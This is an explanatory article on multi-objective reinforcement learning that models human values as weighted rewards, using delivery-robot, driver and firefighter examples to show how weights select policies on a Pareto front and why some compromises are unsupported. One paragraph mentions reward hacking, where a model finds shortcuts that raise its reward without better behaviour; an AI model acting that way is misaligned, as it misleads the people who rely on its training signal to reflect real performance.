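# Learning weights over multiple values and how they select policies on a Pareto front

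## Human values as rewards and value systems as weights

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error to pursue several goals that can conflict. Some researchers use it to model human values. They treat each value, such as safety or achievement, as a goal and score the agent's behaviour separately on each. To choose between courses of action, the agent multiplies each score by a weight, which represents how much that value counts, and adds up the results. A designer can set the weights by hand, or an algorithm can estimate them from people's choices.

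Quite different weights can lead an agent to the same behaviour, and some sensible compromises between values are not optimal under any weights. Both facts affect what one can learn about a person's values from their choices, and how much an error in the weights matters.

### Trajectories, outcomes and the Pareto front

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which describes an agent that acts repeatedly in a changing situation. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, $\tau = ((s_0,a_0),(s_1,a_1),\dots)$. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, in each state. In the ordinary version, each action also has a reward, which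 is a single number, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

In the multi-objective version, each action earns a reward vector, a list with one number per objective (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*). Adding these vectors along a trajectory gives one total per objective. A policy's outcome vector is the average of these totals over all the trajectories the policy may produce, weighted by probability. Many models also discount the future by multiplying a reward by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 for every step of delay.

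Suppose a delivery robot has two values, speed and safety, and six policies to choose from, each with a certain outcome.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Safety | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 4 |

One outcome vector dominates another if it is at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. B, C and E each dominate F, so nobody who wants more of both speed and safety has a reason to pick F. None of the other five outcomes dominates another, because moving between any two of them gains on one value and loses on the other. These five make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes for which no available policy does better on one value without doing worse on another.

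Dominance rules out F but does not decide between B and C. That choice depends on the weights given to each value. With a weight of 1/2 on each value, B ranks first with a score of 6.5. With 1/4 on speed and 3/4 on safety, C ranks first with a score of 7. This way of turning an outcome vector into one number is called linear scalarization.

### A grounding below, a value system above

Two people who disagree about what a robot should do may disagree about what safety means, or only about how much it matters. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) separate the two questions with a two-layer model. The lower layer, the grounding, contains one alignment function per value, which scores each trajectory by how far it promotes or demotes that value. The upper layer, the value system, is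 an agent's ranking of trajectories by all the values together.

Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir give an example of a grounding in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They score a simulated firefighter's actions on professionalism, which favours good practice and safety rules, and on proximity, which favours urgent help to the community. When visibility is poor, stopping to assess and plan scores 1 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity. Containing a fire scores 0.8 for professionalism and 0.2 for proximity. The researchers chose these numbers themselves, so the model already contains a good deal of ethical judgement before any weights are applied.

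They then scored whole protocols with a discount factor of 0.7. A cautious protocol (plan, put out the fire, then evacuate four people) scores 0.83 on professionalism and 0.12 on proximity. Their algorithm found 50 Pareto-optimal protocols, and the one most favourable to proximity scores 0.48 on professionalism and 0.74 on proximity, so neither of these two protocols dominates the other. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also prove that the Pareto-optimal protocols of such a world are exactly the Pareto-optimal policies of the matching multi-objective decision process. This holds because a protocol's alignment with a value is the policy's expected discounted reward on that value multiplied by $1-\gamma$, and multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change which outcomes dominate which.

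In the model of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, the alignment of a trajectory with value $i$ is the sum of the rewards along the way,

$$A_i(\tau) = \sum_t R_i(s_t, a_t),$$

and an agent with weights $w_1,\dots,w_m$ gives the trajectory the score

$$A_{\mathbf w}(\tau) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i A_i(\tau) = \sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i R_i(s_t, a_t).$$

The second equality swaps the order of two sums, which shows that the agent behaves as if it had a single reward for each action, the weighted sum of the separate rewards. Any ordinary reinforcement learning method can therefore search for its best policy. Expectation is linear, so the expected score of a policy is the weighted sum of the entries of its outcome vector.

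### Two routes across town

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate the model with a driver who cares about efficiency (less travel time) and sustainability (less fuel). The driver can go through the congested city centre or take the highway, which is slightly slower but uses much less fuel. A route's alignment with each value is a cost, so it is negative. The driver gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1.

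| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Score with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The highway wins even though it is worse on efficiency, which has twice the weight of sustainability, because its 0.8 gain on sustainability is more than twice its 0.3 loss on efficiency. In some other models of value systems, the values have a strict order of importance, and the second matters only when the options tie on the first. A driver who ranked efficiency first in this way would take the city centre route.

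The pair of weights (2, 1) ranks all routes exactly as (2/3, 1/3) does, since dividing every score by 3 changes no comparison. One can therefore assume that weights sum to 1. Let $w$ be the weight on efficiency and $1-w$ the weight on sustainability. The city route wins when

$$0.3\,w > 0.8\,(1-w), \quad\text{that is, when } w > 8/11 \approx 0.73.$$

The driver's 2/3 falls short of that. So would 0.1 or 0.7, and all three drivers would take the same road.

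### Weights and units

Hayes and colleagues define each weight as the amount that one unit of an objective adds to the score, so a weight's meaning changes with the unit. A weight of 0.67 on efficiency therefore does not, on its own, measure how much someone cares about efficiency.

If the travel times in the route case are in hours, converting them to minutes changes the efficiency figures to −108 and −126. With the old weights of 2 and 1, the city centre now scores −218 and the highway −253.2, so the choice flips even though the driver, the roads and the fuel are the same. Dividing the efficiency weight by 60 restores the original ranking. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are then about 0.03 for efficiency and 0.97 for sustainability, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 before the conversion. The exchange rate stays the same if its units are stated: this driver would accept up to two extra units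 of fuel cost to save an hour.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that every linear value system keeps its ranking of trajectories if one multiplies the alignments with all values by the same positive number and adds to each value any constant that is the same for every trajectory. Multiplying the alignments by a different factor for each value can change the ranking.

In practice, researchers scale the rewards to similar sizes before comparing weights. In a simulated road network based on part of Shanghai, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide each kind of cost by the highest path cost, while Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues keep the alignment of each action between −1 and 1. These conventions make the numbers easier to read, but they do not reveal a natural exchange rate between, say, comfort and fuel. A weight of one half on fuel would express a different preference on a map with a longer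 worst path.

### Why keep the values apart

When an agent combines its rewards linearly, using weights that are agreed and fixed, a designer could write the combined reward down at the start. Hayes and colleagues grant that a traveller who can state preferences as a linear combination needs only conventional optimisation. Separate rewards are useful when nobody can state the weights in advance, when people dispute them, when they change, or when someone wants to know why the agent did what it did.

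According to Hayes and colleagues, engineers usually write a reward, train the agent, look at the result and adjust the reward until the behaviour seems acceptable. This process blindly samples a few weightings and may stop far from the best available policy. The engineer also can't foresee the effect of an adjustment, since doubling the reward for power output need not double the output. The process also leaves engineers to make decisions that belong to others, such as how to trade flood risk against irrigation, which is a matter for a government. In one of their examples, the aim is to engage a wet clutch quickly and smoothly. A first study used a single reward and got acceptable results, but a later one tried several ways of combining the two aims and found better policies.

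Separate scores also make an agent's decisions easier to explain. After smashing a vase, a household robot with a single reward can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected total by 3.451, whereas one with separate objectives can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then tell whether the robot misjudged the risk or weighed it badly. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to researchers who hold that a single reward suffices for general intelligence, argues that because values differ between individuals and cultures, people need a clear account of the available trade-offs to hold an agent to their aims.

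Vamplew and colleagues argued in 2018 that alignment is a multi-objective problem. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates their reasoning that an agent maximising a single misspecified reward may stray far from what people want, and that giving it a separate reward for each aspect of the task may help. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to human values in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a system with one reward per value can recognise the values and respect them as conditions vary.

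*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) links the use of a single reward to two problems. One is the "alignment tax", in which training favours objectives that are easy to improve at the expense of others. The other is reward hacking, in which a model finds shortcuts that raise the reward without better behaviour. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) also attributes the tax to treating objectives as competing terms in a single sum.

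*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model was trained on the equally weighted sum of rewards for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Helpfulness rose from 0.580 to 0.676, but honesty fell from 0.304 to 0.292 and truthfulness from 0.189 to 0.146. The total still rose from 1.07 to 1.11, so it did not reveal the two declines. The declines are weaker evidence against adding rewards than they first appear, because another method, which kept the preference data for each objective separate, improved all three scores and reached a total of 1.26. If the scores are on the same scale as the training rewards, the model trained on the summed reward fell short of the highest achievable sum, partly because of the training method.

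Hayes and colleagues have one more reason for separate objectives, and it cuts against the weighted sum too: some human preferences are not linear.

### What the model assumes and what it leaves out

The weighted score is convenient, but it relies on three assumptions. Alignment adds up over time, so ten small dangers can count as much as one grave danger unless the rewards already penalize the grave one disproportionately. Alignment also adds up across values, so a large enough gain on one value makes up for any loss on another. Finally, weights are never negative, so an agent can be indifferent to a value being demoted but can't prefer it.

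Duties fit badly into this scheme. A person who holds that one must never endanger a pedestrian to save time is rejecting the trade-off, not just giving safety a large weight. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their model is consequentialist, meaning that it judges behaviour by how much good it produces, and that it has no place for imperatives or virtues. Norms can still enter through the chance that someone detects and punishes a violation, but that turns a prohibition into a penalty to be weighed against other outcomes. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues come closer to representing a duty, since a protocol in their framework can forbid an action by giving it probability zero, but decision-makers still choose the protocol for its alignment scores.

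The model also requires a shared grounding. If fairness means balanced give and take to one person and an equal division of work to another, a weight on "fairness" does not measure the same thing in both. In the paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that people in many fields, such as medicine, nearly agree on what their values mean, and that one could not compare people's value systems without such agreement. The second argument is a reason to want a shared grounding, but it does not show that one exists. They concede that the assumption can fail in multicultural societies.

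Agents in the model choose rationally according to their weighted values, and other needs or goals only break ties. Moral psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt hold that quick intuition drives most moral judgement. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do not dispute this. They hypothesize only that a weighted sum can reproduce people's decisions, however people reach them. Their tests use simulated agents built to follow the model, and they have not yet run experiments with real data on sequential decisions.

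People's priorities also shift with the situation. A driver may put efficiency first on the open road and sustainability first in a crowded district, and no single pair of weights describes that driver. The grounding is common to everyone, so raising the reward for saving fuel in crowded districts would also affect drivers who make no such distinction. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest using a different set of weights for each identifiable context. They prefer this to a neural network that combines the values non-linearly, because people could still read the weights.

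## How a weight vector selects a policy, and which policies no weights select

Let $\mathbf v(\pi)$ be the outcome vector of a policy $\pi$. An agent with weight vector $\mathbf w$ looks for the policy with the highest weighted sum,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v(\pi)=\max_{\pi}\sum_i w_i\,v_i(\pi).$$

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes linear functions as by far the most popular way to scalarize. It also raises the questions of when a scalarization method yields Pareto-optimal policies and whether it can yield all of them. A weighted sum yields a Pareto-optimal policy if every weight is positive. Whether weighted sums can yield every Pareto-optimal policy depends on whether the agent may randomize and on what "yield" means.

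### Switching points in the delivery example

The delivery robot's six policies are all deterministic. With a weight of $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on safety, each policy's score is a linear function of $w$.

| Policy | Speed | Safety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | $10w$ |
| B | 8 | 5 | $5+3w$ |
| C | 4 | 8 | $8-4w$ |
| D | 0 | 9 | $9-9w$ |
| E | 5 | 6 | $6-w$ |
| F | 3 | 4 | $4-w$ |

At $w=0$ only safety counts, and D has the highest score, 9. As $w$ rises, D's score falls faster than C's, and the two are equal at $w=1/5$, where $9-9w=8-4w$. B's score reaches C's at $w=3/7$, where $8-4w=5+3w$, and A's reaches B's at $w=5/7$, where $5+3w=10w$.

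| Weight on speed | Best policy |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1/5 | D |
| 1/5 to 3/7 | C |
| 3/7 to 5/7 | B |
| 5/7 to 1 | A |

The robot follows B at both $w=0.45$ and $w=0.7$. But raising $w$ from just 0.42 to 0.44 switches it from C to B, which increases its speed from 4 to 8 and cuts its safety from 8 to 5. An engineer who adjusts the weights by trial and error may therefore make many changes that have no effect before a small one changes the robot's behavior substantially.

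No weight selects E or F, even though E is on the Pareto front (F is not). E outscores B only when $w<1/4$ and outscores C only when $w>2/3$, so at every weight at least one of them scores higher than E. E comes closest at $w=3/7$, where it scores about 5.57 and B and C both score about 6.29.

The best available score, plotted against $w$, is made of four straight segments, and the slope increases at each join. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best weighted score is always a convex, piecewise-linear function of the weights. In the delivery example, this is because each policy's score is a straight line in $w$, and the best score at any $w$ is the highest of these lines.

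### A line pushed across a polygon

The same choice has a geometric picture. Plot the outcomes with speed on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. All the points with a given score $c$ lie on the line

$$w\cdot\text{speed}+(1-w)\cdot\text{safety}=c.$$

Increasing $c$ moves the line outwards without tilting it. The weight vector is perpendicular to the line and points in the direction the line moves. The best policy is the last one the line touches as it moves outwards. With three values, the line becomes a plane and the rest stays the same.

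At a switching point, the line runs along the segment that joins two policies. Moving from D to C gains 4 units of speed and loses 1 of safety, so the two policies tie when $4w=1-w$, which again gives $w=1/5$. Moving from C to B gains 4 units of speed and loses 3 of safety, and moving from B to A gains 2 and loses 5. The robot gives up more safety for each unit of speed as it gets faster, and at each switching point the weighted gain in speed equals the weighted loss in safety. E lies behind the segment from C to B, so at every weight B or C scores higher than E.

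The robot can fill in the dent by choosing between policies at random. If it flips a fair coin before each delivery to choose between B and C, its expected outcome is (6, 6.5), halfway between the two. By varying the probabilities across all the policies, it can achieve any expected outcome in the pentagon with corners A, B, C, D and F. E lies inside the pentagon. F is a corner, but it faces the origin, so no positive weights on speed and safety select it.

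Every problem with finitely many states and actions has this shape once the agent may randomise. For discounted problems, the argument goes through the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, define it as

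$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big],$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. Each entry of the outcome vector depends on it linearly. For value $i$, with reward function $R_i$,

$$(1-\gamma)\,v_i(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R_i(s,a)\,\mu_\pi(s,a).$$

The possible occupancy measures are the non-negative solutions of a finite list of linear equations, one for each state $s'$:

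$$\sum_a\mu(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Here $p_0$ gives the starting probabilities and $P$ the transition probabilities. Each equation requires the visits to a state to match the arrivals there. The entries of $\mu$ add up to 1, so the solutions form a convex polytope, which is a bounded region with flat sides. A linear map sends a polytope to a polytope, so the achievable outcome vectors also form a polytope.

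Any solution $\mu$ also translates back into a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a)/\sum_{b}\mu(s,b)$. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that deterministic policies reach all the corners of the outcome polytope. The Pareto front lies on the polytope's boundary.

Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, find a similar geometry for agents that optimise long-run average costs instead of discounted totals. They show that neighbouring corners of the polytope of occupancy measures correspond to deterministic policies that differ in a single state. An agent can therefore reach any point on the edge between two such corners by randomising in that state.

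The probability it needs there is not always the obvious one. Suppose the agent wants a half-and-half blend of two policies, and one of them spends 20% of its time in the state where they differ while the other spends 10%. By Luo and Pappas's formula the agent should then follow the first policy's action on two thirds of its visits to that state, because

$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.1}=\frac23.$$

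### Positive weights and Pareto optimality

The proof that positive weights give a Pareto-optimal policy takes a few lines. Suppose $\pi$ has the highest weighted sum, all weights are positive, and some other policy $\pi'$ dominates $\pi$. Then $v_i(\pi')-v_i(\pi)$ is at least zero for every value $i$ and above zero for at least one. Multiplying each difference by its positive weight and adding gives

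$$\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v(\pi')-\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v(\pi)>0,$$

so $\pi'$ has a higher weighted sum than $\pi$, which contradicts the assumption.

The last step can fail when a weight is zero, because the only improvement may be on the value with that weight. Suppose there were a seventh policy with outcome (10, −2), as fast as A but less safe. At $w=1$ it would tie with A, so an algorithm could return it even though A dominates it. At any weight below 1, A would score higher. In general, a maximiser under a zero weight is only guaranteed to be weakly Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy does better on every value. A zero weight does no harm if only one outcome attains the top score, because a dominating policy would have to score at least as high. This is the case at both extremes in the actual delivery example, where D alone has the top score at $w=0$ and A alone has it at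 $w=1$.

Conversely, Luo and Pappas prove that every Pareto-optimal corner of the polytope is best for some strictly positive weight vector. Their theorem relies on the polytope, and so on randomised policies being available. The six deterministic policies alone do not form a polytope, and among them E is Pareto-optimal but not best for any strictly positive weight vector.

### The undominated policy that no weights choose

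A Pareto-optimal policy is supported if it is best for at least one weight vector. Of the six policies, A, B, C and D are supported, and E is Pareto-optimal but unsupported.

A town that requires a speed of at least 5 and a safety of at least 6 will choose E, because it is the only one of the six that meets both requirements. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar case at a mine. If the owner sells each mineral at a fixed price per kilo, the owner wants to maximise a weighted sum, with the prices as weights. But the owner may have to choose between a site rich in one mineral, a site rich in another, and a poorer site that has some of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients. If no pair of prices would make that site the most profitable, an owner who chooses it isn't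 maximising a weighted sum of the two quantities.

The same is true of someone who picks E out of the six. An algorithm that assumes linear weights must treat that choice as a mistake or as noise, even if the person is sure of it.

If the robot may choose between policies at random, anyone who cares only about averages has no reason to choose E. An even mixture of B and C gives (6, 6.5), which beats E's (5, 6) on both values. Any mixture that picks B with a probability between 1/4 and 2/3 dominates E. Roijers and colleagues point out that only neighbours on the front should be mixed. An even mixture of A and D, for example, gives (5, 4.5), which E dominates.

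E therefore matters only where randomising is impossible or unacceptable. Roijers and colleagues mention medicine, where it may be wrong to choose a patient's treatment at random. Each patient receives only one treatment, so a good average over many patients does little for a patient whose own result is bad.

Sometimes an agent can get the benefit of a mixture by alternating between policies instead of choosing at random. A robot that makes many deliveries could follow B on odd days and C on even days, and its daily average would approach (6, 6.5). Roijers and colleagues adapt an example by White (1982) in which an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). No other fixed choice of action dominates always taking the third, which earns (10, 10) with a discount factor of 0.9. Alternating between the other two actions, starting with the first, earns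 about (15.8, 14.2). Alternation dominates always taking the third action whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. Below that, the agent discounts the second step so heavily that the 3 it earns there on the second objective doesn't make up for the 0 in the first step.

According to Roijers and colleagues, one needs the full list of Pareto-optimal deterministic policies only if the preferences may be non-linear, nobody has specified them in advance, and the agent must act deterministically. If the preferences are linear, or if the agent may randomise, a convex coverage set is enough. This set contains a best policy for every weight vector. For the delivery robot, it is A, B, C and D.

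### Does a sweep of the weights cover the front?

Some researchers claim that going through all the weight vectors produces the whole Pareto front, and Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) prove this for convex fronts in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The proof assumes a perfect teacher who can compare any two behaviours under any given weight vector. Their algorithm goes through the weight vectors one by one and keeps every policy that no other policy beats under the current one. This recovers the entire front because each policy on a convex front is unbeaten under at least one weight vector.

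This is correct as a statement about existence, but some policies are not the unique optimum for any weight vector. At $w=3/7$ the robot's policies B and C both score 44/7, and so does every mixture of them, because the weight vector is perpendicular to the edge between B and C. The even mixture is optimal only at this weight, where it ties with B, C and every other mixture of the two. In practice a sweep is likely to return only corners, since a problem with a single additive reward always has a deterministic optimal policy and many standard algorithms return one.

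Mu and colleagues replace the infinitely many weight vectors with a finite grid. To justify this, they assume that the best policy at one weight vector stays best at all weight vectors within some small distance. The assumption fails at every switching point. For example, B and C tie at $w=3/7$, but C is better when $w$ is slightly lower and B is better when it is slightly higher.

The failure affects corners and mixtures differently. A grid of weights 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 finds all four supported policies in the delivery example, because each is optimal over an interval at least 0.2 wide. The grid happens to include 1/5, where all mixtures of C and D tie. But it misses 3/7, the only weight at which mixtures of B and C are optimal, and 5/7, the only weight at which mixtures of A and B are optimal.

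For fronts that are not convex, Mu and colleagues propose a different procedure. The teacher compares policies on one value at a time, and the algorithm discards any policy that another beats on all of them. It would keep E. But the procedure checks dominance directly and no longer uses weights to express a trade-off. It also compares policies in pairs, and a problem with only ten states and four actions per state has more than a million deterministic policies.

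In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues distinguish between covering the front and controlling where on it the agent ends up. If the agent must act deterministically, linear scalarization can miss Pareto-optimal policies. With randomised policies it covers them all, but users have less control, because one set of weights may leave many policies tied. Luo and Pappas write that traversing all the weight vectors is neither tractable nor sufficient for constructing the front. That is too pessimistic if one is willing to add a step, because they also prove that the edge between two neighbouring Pareto-optimal corners lies on the front. With two values, one can therefore use weights to find the corners and fill in the rest by mixing neighbours, though the weights don't determine which mixture a person wants.

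### Scoring a policy by its largest shortfall

Other scalarizations can choose E. The best known is named after the mathematician Chebyshev (also spelled Tchebycheff). It starts from an ideal point $\mathbf z$ that combines the best attainable result on each value, here (10, 9), which no policy of the robot achieves. It then looks for the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from that point is smallest:

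$$\min_\pi\ \max_i\ w_i\,\big(z_i-v_i(\pi)\big).$$

With a weight of 3/8 on speed and 5/8 on safety, the six policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Speed shortfall × 3/8 | Safety shortfall × 5/8 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5.625 | 5.625 |
| B | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 2.25 | 0.625 | 2.25 |
| D | 3.75 | 0 | 3.75 |
| E | 1.875 | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| F | 2.625 | 3.125 | 3.125 |

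The weights 3/8 and 5/8 select E. They are inversely proportional to its shortfalls, 5 and 3, so the two weighted shortfalls are equal. For any Pareto-optimal outcome that falls short of the ideal on every value, the same method gives weights that select it. Other weights also select E, as long as the weight on speed is between 1/3 and 4/9. The points with equal scores now form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and a corner fits into the dent where E lies.

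A weighted sum with the same weights, 3/8 and 5/8, would choose C. In a weighted sum, a weight is how much one more unit is worth, while in Chebyshev scalarization it is the penalty on one unit of shortfall. Weights learned under one rule therefore can't simply be used in the other.

Under the plain version, a policy can tie with one that dominates it. For example, a policy with outcome (5, 7) would dominate E but tie with it at 1.875, because the rule depends only on the larger shortfall. Roijers and colleagues give a version that breaks such ties by subtracting a very small multiple of the sum of all the shortfalls. They cite a proof by Perny and Weng (2010) that every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some weights under this version.

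When the robot may randomise, Chebyshev scalarization with the same weights no longer chooses E. It picks B with probability 13/27 (about 0.48) and otherwise C. The expected outcome is roughly (5.93, 6.56), and the largest weighted shortfall falls from 1.875 to 1.53. So the rule singles out one mixture, which no weighted sum can do. Raising the weight on speed from 0.375 to 0.4 raises the probability of B to about 0.53 and shifts the expected outcome slightly, to about (6.12, 6.41).

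Kubo and colleagues prove that this kind of control is available in general. They use a smooth version of the rule,

$$u(\mathbf v,\mathbf w)=-\tau\log\sum_i\exp\!\left(\frac{w_i(z_i-v_i)}{\tau}\right),$$

which approaches the Chebyshev rule as the positive number $\tau$ shrinks to zero. In a finite discounted problem with randomised policies, each strictly positive weight vector then has exactly one optimal outcome vector. That outcome is Pareto-optimal, and every point of the front is optimal for some weights. As long as no weight falls below a fixed minimum, a small change in the weights changes the outcome by at most a constant multiple of that change, so there are no jumps. The guarantees cover small problems in which the agent can tabulate every state. Kubo and colleagues also built a neural-network version, to which the proofs do not extend. On eight benchmark tasks it had the best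 average rank among recent methods for hypervolume, a measure of how much of the outcome space the policies it found dominate.

A simpler non-linear rule maximises the lowest value. For the delivery robot, this means choosing B with probability 4/7 and otherwise C, which gives about 6.29 on both values. The convex curve of best weighted scores has the same minimum, at $w=3/7$. This equality holds in general, and *The Max-Min Formulation* uses it to replace the maximisation with a search for the weights that minimise the best weighted score. At $w=3/7$ all mixtures of B and C tie, so the agent must still work out the mixing probability separately. The rule also compares speed directly with safety, which makes sense only if both are on a common scale.

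Non-linear rules make computation harder because the agent can no longer score each step separately and add up the scores. In an example of the Chebyshev rule from Roijers and colleagues, the agent earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0), with an ideal of (3, 3) and equal weights. The total is (3, 3), which has no shortfall, but scoring each step separately and adding the scores gives −3.03. Standard methods that build up the score step by step therefore don't directly apply. Other methods do, such as Qiu and colleagues' learning algorithm for randomised policies, which brings the error in the Chebyshev score below $\varepsilon$ with a number of trials that grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

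Luo and Pappas prove that for any scoring rule under which improving on one value always raises the score, some optimal policy mixes at most as many deterministic policies as there are values.

### Average outcomes and single trips

Once the rule is non-linear, it matters whether the agent averages before or after applying it. Let $u$ be a utility function that turns an outcome vector into a single number, and let $\mathbf R$ be the total reward vector of a single trajectory. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, set out two criteria:

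$$\text{SER}=u\big(\mathbb E[\mathbf R]\big),\qquad \text{ESR}=\mathbb E\big[u(\mathbf R)\big].$$

Scalarised expected returns (SER) applies the utility function to the average outcome. It suits an agent that repeats a task many times for someone who cares about the long-run average. Expected scalarised returns (ESR) applies the utility function to the outcome of each trajectory and then averages the results. It suits cases where each run matters on its own. Rădulescu and colleagues contrast a commuter who has a monthly travel budget with one who can't be late on any day. The two criteria always give the same value for a linear utility function, because expectation is linear.

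They can disagree sharply about the delivery robot. Suppose a customer scores a delivery by its speed if its safety is at least 6 and gives it zero otherwise.

| Policy | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 |
| Coin flip between B and C | 6 | 2 |

The coin flip has an average safety of 6.5, which passes the test under SER. But on any single trip, the robot has a one-in-two chance of following B, which has a safety of only 5, and the customer gives such a trip a score of zero. Under ESR, E is the robot's best policy even when randomised policies are allowed, because a mixture's score is the average of the scores of the policies it mixes, and none of those scores is above 5. A preference over single trips is therefore one reason randomising can be unacceptable.

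In *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues extend dominance to such preferences by comparing whole distributions of outcomes instead of averages. One policy dominates another if their distributions differ and the first has at least as high an expected utility under every utility function that never falls when a value rises. The coin flip does not dominate E in this sense, because the customer just described prefers E. They motivate the definition with a self-driving car whose passengers differ in how much risk they tolerate. Two ways of driving may have the same average safety even though one carries a small chance of disaster, and a weighted sum of averages cannot tell them apart.

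Under ESR, a good policy may have to depend on the rewards already earned as well as the current state. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, the utility is the lower of two reward totals, and an agent in a given state must choose between a final reward of (4, 4) and one of (0, 5). If it has already earned (3, 3), it should take (4, 4) and finish with (7, 7). If it has already earned (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) and finish with (5, 5), because the alternative, (9, 4), has a lower minimum.

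This bears on the dispute over whether a single reward can express every goal, a view that Roijers and colleagues trace to Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis". Cai and colleagues show that problems under ESR can be converted to a single reward. They add the running totals to the state and reward the agent at each step for the change in utility, adjusted for discounting. The changes add up to the final utility, so ordinary algorithms apply. However, this makes the set of states much larger, which Roijers and colleagues warn can make the problem intractable.

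Under SER, even this conversion can fail, because an ordinary additive reward never makes a mixture strictly better than all of the policies it mixes. So no additive reward can reproduce the preference of someone who values the average outcome (6, 6.5) above anything the robot can reach without randomising.

### Priorities and thresholds

People often state their values as an order of priority or as a minimum standard. Weights can sometimes imitate these.

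If safety comes first and speed only breaks ties, the robot chooses D. Any $w$ below 1/5 gives the same choice and ranks all six policies in order of safety. For a fixed, finite list of outcomes, a small enough weight on speed always reproduces a strict priority for safety, but how small it must be depends on the list. If the robot gained an option with outcome (10, 8.99), a strict priority would still favour D, while a weighted sum would switch to the new option unless $w$ was below about 0.001. If the new option's safety were 8.9999, that limit would be a hundred times lower. No positive weight works for every possible list, and a weight of zero doesn't let speed break ties, so no choice of weights can express a strict priority as a general ranking of outcomes.

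When an objective has a minimum acceptable value, the best policy can be one that no weights select. Roijers and colleagues stress that a constraint differs from an ordinary objective because any policy that violates it ranks below every policy that satisfies all the constraints. If the robot must have a safety of at least 5 and should otherwise be as fast as possible, the best of the six policies is B, which weights between 3/7 and 5/7 also select. If the minimum is 6, the best is E, which no weights select. If only the average safety has to reach 6 and the robot may randomise, it should follow B two thirds of the time and C otherwise, for an expected outcome of about (6.67, 6). The weight 3/7 matches the exchange rate on the edge between B and C, 4 units of speed for 3 of safety, so it scores every mixture of the two equally, and the threshold is needed to choose among them.

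If a designer tries to enforce the minimum of 6 by raising the weight on safety, the robot will switch directly from B to C and lose 4 units of speed. E would have met the minimum on every trip while losing 3 units, and the mixture would have met it on average while losing 1.33.

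## Why different weights can produce the same behaviour

The delivery robot follows B at every weight on speed between 3/7 and 5/7. It has infinitely many possible weights and only six policies, so some policies must be chosen at many weights. Agents with different weights may also act alike because their values don't conflict where they act, because the environment gives them few options, or because a learned policy fails to respond to its weights.

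### Equivalence regions

Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020), in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, studied robots that carry materials through a factory. Users draw traffic rules on a map, and the system learns how much each rule matters from their choices between pairs of routes. Wilde and colleagues call two weight vectors equivalent if the same route is optimal for both, and they call a set of equivalent vectors an equivalence region. The robot doesn't need the user's exact weights, because any equivalent vector gives the same route. The system relies on this when it chooses which routes to show.

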